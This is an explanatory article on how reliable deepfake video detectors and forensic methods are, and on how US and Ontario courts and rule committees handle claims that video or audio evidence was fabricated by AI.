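Routing labelled fewer genuine clips as fake, but it also caught fewer fakes. The rates imply that the set had about 30 genuine clips and 60 fakes, so the number of genuine clips labelled fake fell from about 14 to 9. If routing made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 27% of the time, so the drop was not statistically significant. Labelling every clip fake would have been about 67% accurate.

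With flat averaging, the system flagged genuine clips slightly more often than fakes. With either of the other methods, a flag was only about 1.2 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine clip. Wyton and Rehman say that the content detectors perform close to chance on compressed, unfamiliar video. Adding more detectors of that quality doesn't help, because multiplying likelihood ratios of 1 still gives 1. The cascade's clear advantage was speed, at 5.1 seconds per clip instead of 11.3.

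Grossman's team in Canada, about halfway through a two-year project to build a free, open-source tool for courts, has had trouble at an earlier stage. Its algorithms gave conflicting results in both real situations where Grossman tried them. Grossman told Loriggio that part of the difficulty is that files lose metadata and change as they are compressed and repeatedly shared, and that the original may be gone by the time a case begins. The team now doubts that a single tool can solve the problem.

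A three-to-two split among detectors is weak evidence, even if each detector is fairly good. Suppose five independent detectors each catch 80% of fakes and wrongly flag 20% of real videos. A flag is then four times as likely for a fake as for a real video, and a pass is a quarter as likely. Three flags and two passes are 4 × 4 × 4 × ¼ × ¼ = 4 times as likely for a fake, the same as a single flag. Five flags would be 1,024 times as likely. But if all five detectors relied on the same trace, five flags might be only four times as likely for a fake. A court therefore needs to know how the detectors' errors overlap, as well as how many detectors flagged the video.

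Some newer systems try to imitate an examiner's reasoning. *Multi-Agent Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) uses separate AI agents to assess texture, lighting, motion and physics, and another to weigh their findings. In one example, a single model classified a fake as real, while the agents detected waxy skin, uniform lighting, fingers that changed shape and hair that didn't move. On Liu and colleagues' reposted videos, however, the system had an AUC of only 0.53. All the agents' findings come from the same frames, so compression can weaken them all at once.

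### How examiners combine findings

An examiner can use evidence that isn't fed into a set of automated detectors, such as the phone, an earlier copy of the file or a power-grid log. When two findings conflict, the examiner can also record test clips to find out why, which software that only counts the detectors' votes can't do.

SWGDE's image guidance recommends setting out competing propositions before the examination, such as "the image is authentic" and "the image is not authentic". A likelihood ratio often needs a narrower alternative, because "not authentic" could mean that a generator made the whole video, that somebody swapped a face, or that the woman in the invented case filmed a screen. The fingerprint is strong evidence against the proposition that somebody copied a generated file to her phone, but its likelihood ratio is about 1 if the alternative is that she filmed a screen.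 A useful report would give both conclusions instead of one overall figure.

For video, SWGDE also requires another examiner with similar qualifications to review the analyses and conclusions. A reviewer may notice that a colleague has counted one upload twice. But two examiners who use the same files, software and assumptions can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't double the evidence.

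None of the tests above measures how often a full examination reaches the wrong conclusion. The 2025 contest was blind, but it tested software. The 13 AI specialists in Liu and colleagues' study judged clips by watching them, without a phone or an original file to examine. Forensic analysts did better than the detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024, which is encouraging, but we still don't know the error rate of an examiner who combines a sensor fingerprint, a grid match and file structure.

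In a blind test of that skill, examiners would receive genuine and fake videos, along with phones and logs, disguised as ordinary cases. The test would have to be very large to confirm a figure such as 300 directly. In the invented case, all three findings should occur together in only 0.12% of fakes. Even if they never occurred together in the test, the laboratory would need about 2,500 fakes to be 95% confident that the true rate was that low. A smaller study could still show whether multiplying the ratios was badly wrong. If a laboratory filmed 100 generated videos from screens and most passed all three tests, examiners would know not to multiply the ratios when screen filming was a plausible explanation.

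## What do courts require, and can forensics supply it?

Full forensic examinations have no known error rate. How much that matters depends on who needs the answer, what material they can examine, and what they can do with an inconclusive result.

| | Usual material | Usual time | Errors that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Sometimes the original phone, plus witnesses under oath | Weeks or months | Both kinds, since either can cost somebody a case or their liberty |
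| Newsroom | A copy, and perhaps contact with whoever posted it | Hours | Publishing a fake |
| Platform | The file as the user uploaded it, often already a copy | Seconds | Mislabelling real videos in large numbers |

A newsroom can use a test that is often inconclusive, because it can hold back a video it cannot verify. A platform can tolerate many missed fakes, but with a false positive rate of even 0.1%, it would mislabel 10,000 of every 10 million real videos as fake. A judge has more time and better material than either, but eventually has to rule, even if the forensic evidence is inconclusive.

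Courts don't always have months, though. Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, told NBC News that somebody could clone a spouse's voice, create a threatening message and take it to a courthouse. A judge would sign a restraining order "every single time", Schlegel said. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) included the interview in the papers for its May meeting.

### How a video becomes evidence

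In US federal courts, a party who offers a video must authenticate it under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. This requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the video is what the party says it is. The jury then decides whether to believe it. Testimony from the person who filmed the video is normally enough, so a video can reach the jury without forensic examination.

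The same threshold applies to sound. In Burnley v. Valentin, a 2026 dispute over a settlement, the defendant said a recorded phone call was a deepfake. A federal court in Virginia found the recording authentic because a witness who knew the defendant's voice had identified it. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the committee, objects that a good voice clone can fool this kind of witness.

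### A fake witness in California and a false indictment in Texas

In 2025 Judge Victoria Kolakowski dismissed a California housing lawsuit, Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield, because the plaintiffs had submitted deepfakes as evidence. Two videos supposedly showed a witness speaking. Kolakowski compared them with an authentic video of the same person and found that the accent, rhythm, gestures and facial expressions were very different. The speaker in the disputed videos spoke in a monotone, and the mouth movements did not match the words. In another exhibit, somebody had added a man in colour to a black-and-white picture from a doorbell camera.

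Metadata provided further evidence. NBC News reported that one video's metadata listed an iPhone 6, but the plaintiffs' account of the file depended on features found only on the iPhone 15 or later. The mismatch contradicted their account but did not show that AI had made the video.

Capra thinks the video was one of the worst deepfakes ever, so the case is poor evidence that judges can spot good ones. Kolakowski also suspected other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them.

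In Texas, an informant gave federal authorities false audiovisual evidence that led to an innocent person's indictment. The government later had the case dismissed without explaining why. The details emerged only when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice in United States v. Hernandez.

A judge mentioned the Texas case in a survey on deepfakes by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. The center defined deepfakes in the survey as AI creations, so the judge may have believed the informant used AI. But in its summary, the center does not say whether the informant did, how the informant made the recordings, or how anyone discovered they were false. The case shows that fabricated recordings can get an innocent person indicted, but it does not show that AI-generated video has done so.

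### What judges have seen

The center sent the survey to federal trial and bankruptcy judges in January 2026, and 931 of them, or 45%, replied. Of the 929 who answered the main question, 15 had faced a claim that a video, photograph or sound recording was a deepfake. Ten of those 15 had faced only one such claim in 2024 and 2025.

The count could be too high or too low. The judges gave enough detail for the center to find four of the cases, and one of those concerned a zoomed-in clip rather than a deepfake. But some disputes never appear in court records, and judges cannot report fakes that nobody challenged.

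Of the 905 judges who had never faced a challenge and answered this question, 745 (82%) would require the challenger to make an initial showing to support the challenge. Among the 679 who described what that showing should be, the largest group, 283 judges, would want at least some evidence, such as an affidavit. Another 240 would accept an argument that went beyond speculation, and only 22 would insist on expert evidence.

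Judges with experience of the problem were less strict. Only 8 of 17 had required an initial showing, although two of the 17 had not said whether they had faced a challenge. Of the 15 judges who had faced one, five (33%) wanted to amend the rules on authenticity, compared with 55% of the others. Fifteen judges are too few to show that experience changes opinions, but their answers suggest that some courts can manage with the existing rules.

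### Who would have to prove what

Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* traces the proposed Rule 901(c) to a 2024 proposal by Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman. In November 2024, the committee considered a version covering "potentially fabricated or altered electronic evidence", according to *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. The current draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so that ordinary sharpening of security footage doesn't trigger a dispute. A forger who cut a sentence from a video with conventional software would therefore still face only the existing low threshold of Rule 901.

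Under the draft, the challenger must first offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated some or all of the video. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the video must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognises a voice would ordinarily no longer be enough. The challenger must give reasonable notice before trial, leaving time to examine the phone.

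The challenger often has only a copy of the video, and may have to rely on visible flaws or a trained detector. The other side is more likely to have the phone said to have recorded it, which allows stronger tests. A judge who demanded too much proof from the challenger could admit a good fake because the person who made it controlled the best evidence. Letting the challenger's expert examine the phone before the judge rules would reduce this risk.

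If courts accepted any detector's verdict, a challenger could try several until one flagged a real video as fake. The winner of the 2025 detection contest wrongly flagged 12% of real videos. If a challenger tried five detectors with that error rate, and their errors were independent, at least one would flag a real video 47% of the time. The judge should ask how many detectors the challenger tried and see all the results.

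The party offering the video can meet the standard with modest forensic evidence. Suppose the challenger's evidence leaves a 40% chance that the video is genuine. A forensic finding that is three times as likely for a genuine video as for a fake would raise this to 67%, enough to admit the video. In a criminal trial, the jury would still need proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

### When the evidence comes from AI

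Proposed Rule 707 covers AI output that a party openly presents as evidence, such as a detector's score. If an expert relies on the score, Rule 702 on expert testimony already applies. But a police officer might run the detector and show the jury a printout without knowing how often the software is wrong. Rule 707 would hold that printout to the same reliability requirements as expert testimony.

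The committee published a first version for public comment in August 2025. In May 2026 it revised the text so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the AI, unless other proof, such as convincing validation tests, showed that the output was reliable. Furman reports that the committee put off a second round of public comment until it had heard from technology experts.

The US Justice Department opposed the earlier version, arguing that existing rules were sufficient. It also warned that a crime laboratory could win a challenge to a tool in one court and face the same challenge in the next, while opponents might cite a single loss in every other court. Nicole Owens, who heads the federal defender's office in Idaho, replied that police witnesses already present AI results they cannot explain, often without any written ruling. Her argument is particularly strong for video detectors,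 because their false positive rates differ so much that a jury can't interpret a result of "fake" without knowing the rate for that detector.

Before the October 2026 meeting, LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* also warned that even if a judge admits AI evidence as reliable, the opposing lawyer may have no expert to cross-examine about it at trial.

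The committee had planned to hear at that meeting whether either rule was needed. The members heard from OpenAI and Meta, but it is unclear whether they voted on either draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, which falls short of a decision to abandon it. In May the committee had decided to keep Rule 901(c) in reserve because courts had seen so few cases. Capra had calculated that even if the committee approved the rule for public comment at that meeting, it could not take effect before December 2028, so judges will have to use the existing rules for at least two more years.

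Ontario, the Canadian province where Grossman teaches, may move sooner. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the committee expected to release the text in November. Ontario's Evidence Act currently has a threshold for electronic records much like Rule 901's. The party offering a record needs evidence capable of supporting a finding that the record is what they claim it is.

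### Which forensic methods could meet Rule 702?

Under Rule 702, a party who calls an expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other researchers have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. Judges do not have to treat these as a checklist. Some states, including New York, rely mainly on general acceptance.

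Neither Rule 702 nor Daubert sets a maximum error rate, and a method can be reliable enough for one conclusion but not for another. The sensor fingerprint has the best case for admission as evidence that a particular phone recorded a video, because researchers have tested it on a large scale. For a modern phone, the examiner should also be able to show the court results from the controls for compression and for other phones of the same model. Given a match, an expert could reasonably testify that the phone recorded the frames, but would need other evidence to say that the events were real, because the phone could have filmed a screen.

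File structure is also a reasonable basis for testimony about a file's history, because the opposing expert can open the same file, find the same boxes and compare them with a fresh recording from the phone. It is much weaker evidence that a generator made the pictures, because its error rate on that question is unknown.

Mains frequency analysis could meet the courts' standard for dating a long audio recording when a good log of the grid's frequency exists. Mains frequency analysis and checks on whether sounds fit visible impacts are still too undeveloped to meet that standard as tests for generated video.

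Trained detectors satisfy some of the Daubert factors, since researchers have tested them extensively and published the results. But the results are often poor and depend heavily on the video. A lawyer could use a detector's flag as a reason to examine the phone, but it would be weak support for an expert's opinion that a video is fake. According to a legal article in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, detectors also often give a figure such as "86% likelihood" without accounting for compression or lighting as possible explanations.

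A laboratory can improve on this by measuring the error rate for the kind of video in the case. Suppose an examiner records 300 real clips on the same model of phone, in similar light, and sends them through the same messaging app. If the detector flags none of them, the examiner can be 95% confident that its false positive rate on such clips is no more than about 1%. Measuring the detection rate would require a separate test on fakes from the suspected generator.

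The Justice Department goes further and argues that only validation by the laboratory itself is meaningful, because its equipment, staff and purpose differ from those of a university. Those differences are a good reason not to rely on a published benchmark alone. But a laboratory can also design a test that is too easy, so the draft note to Rule 707 sensibly tells judges to consider whether independent evaluators have had access to the system.

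Lars Daniel, a forensic expert with more than 16 years of experience, argued in Forbes that when authenticity is seriously disputed, only examining the source device consistently gives a reliable answer. Daniel looks at how a file fits with the thousands of others on the phone and with the phone's records of apps, times and locations. Rule 702 permits an opinion based on experience if the expert explains how that experience supports the conclusion. A court could therefore admit this kind of evidence without an overall error rate, although the jury would have less information for deciding how much weight to give it.

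### Calling a real video fake

As fakes become more convincing, people can also dismiss genuine recordings as AI. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend". In State v. Amyda, an Iowa sexual abuse case, the defendant argued without evidence that a video showing the crime was a deepfake. The appeal court upheld the video's admission in 2026, but treated the claim as something the jury could weigh.

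New York's highest court demanded more of the party offering the evidence in Matter of M.S., a family court case in which videos appeared to show the sexual abuse of a child. The judges ruled four to three in February 2026 that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. The majority held that showing furniture from the real room was not enough, because forgers often build fakes from real details. That reasoning is sound for partly altered videos, whose backgrounds may be genuine. But the dissenting judges objected that the only basis for suspecting a deepfake was the technical skill of a person who had held the videos. They asked how anyone could authenticate a video if matching details did not count. The ruling did not establish whether the videos were fake.

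Judges can already limit baseless claims that evidence is fake. In United States v. Peterson (2019), a federal appeal court agreed that a defendant could not show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In Lee v. City of Troy (2021), a judge set aside a verdict after a lawyer told the jury, without basis, that the other side's videos were "manufactured". The draft note to Rule 901(c) cites both decisions.

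The law professor Ed Cheng argues that courts do not need a special rule, because jurors will learn to trust videos less and rely more on the witnesses who present them. Capra replies that fakes would fool many jurors in the meantime, and that general distrust does not help jurors tell a fake from a genuine recording. Relying on witnesses also works badly when a video matters most, such as when the person who filmed it has died or has a criminal record that makes jurors doubt their word. A match between the video and the sensor in that person's phone, or an early copy held by a cloud provider, could support the recording without requiring jurors to trust the person who filmed it.

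Such evidence costs money, even when the claim of fakery is weak. In DeMissie v. Ford, a man suing over a confrontation with casino security alleged that somebody had inserted words he never said into police and casino recordings. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance footage. The police supplied a statement from a systems administrator, and the casino's owner paid for a forensic report that called the casino's files authentic "to a high degree of professional certainty". The judge also watched the footage before rejecting the claim in 2026. A tenant with a phone video of a landlord's threats may not be able to afford such a report.
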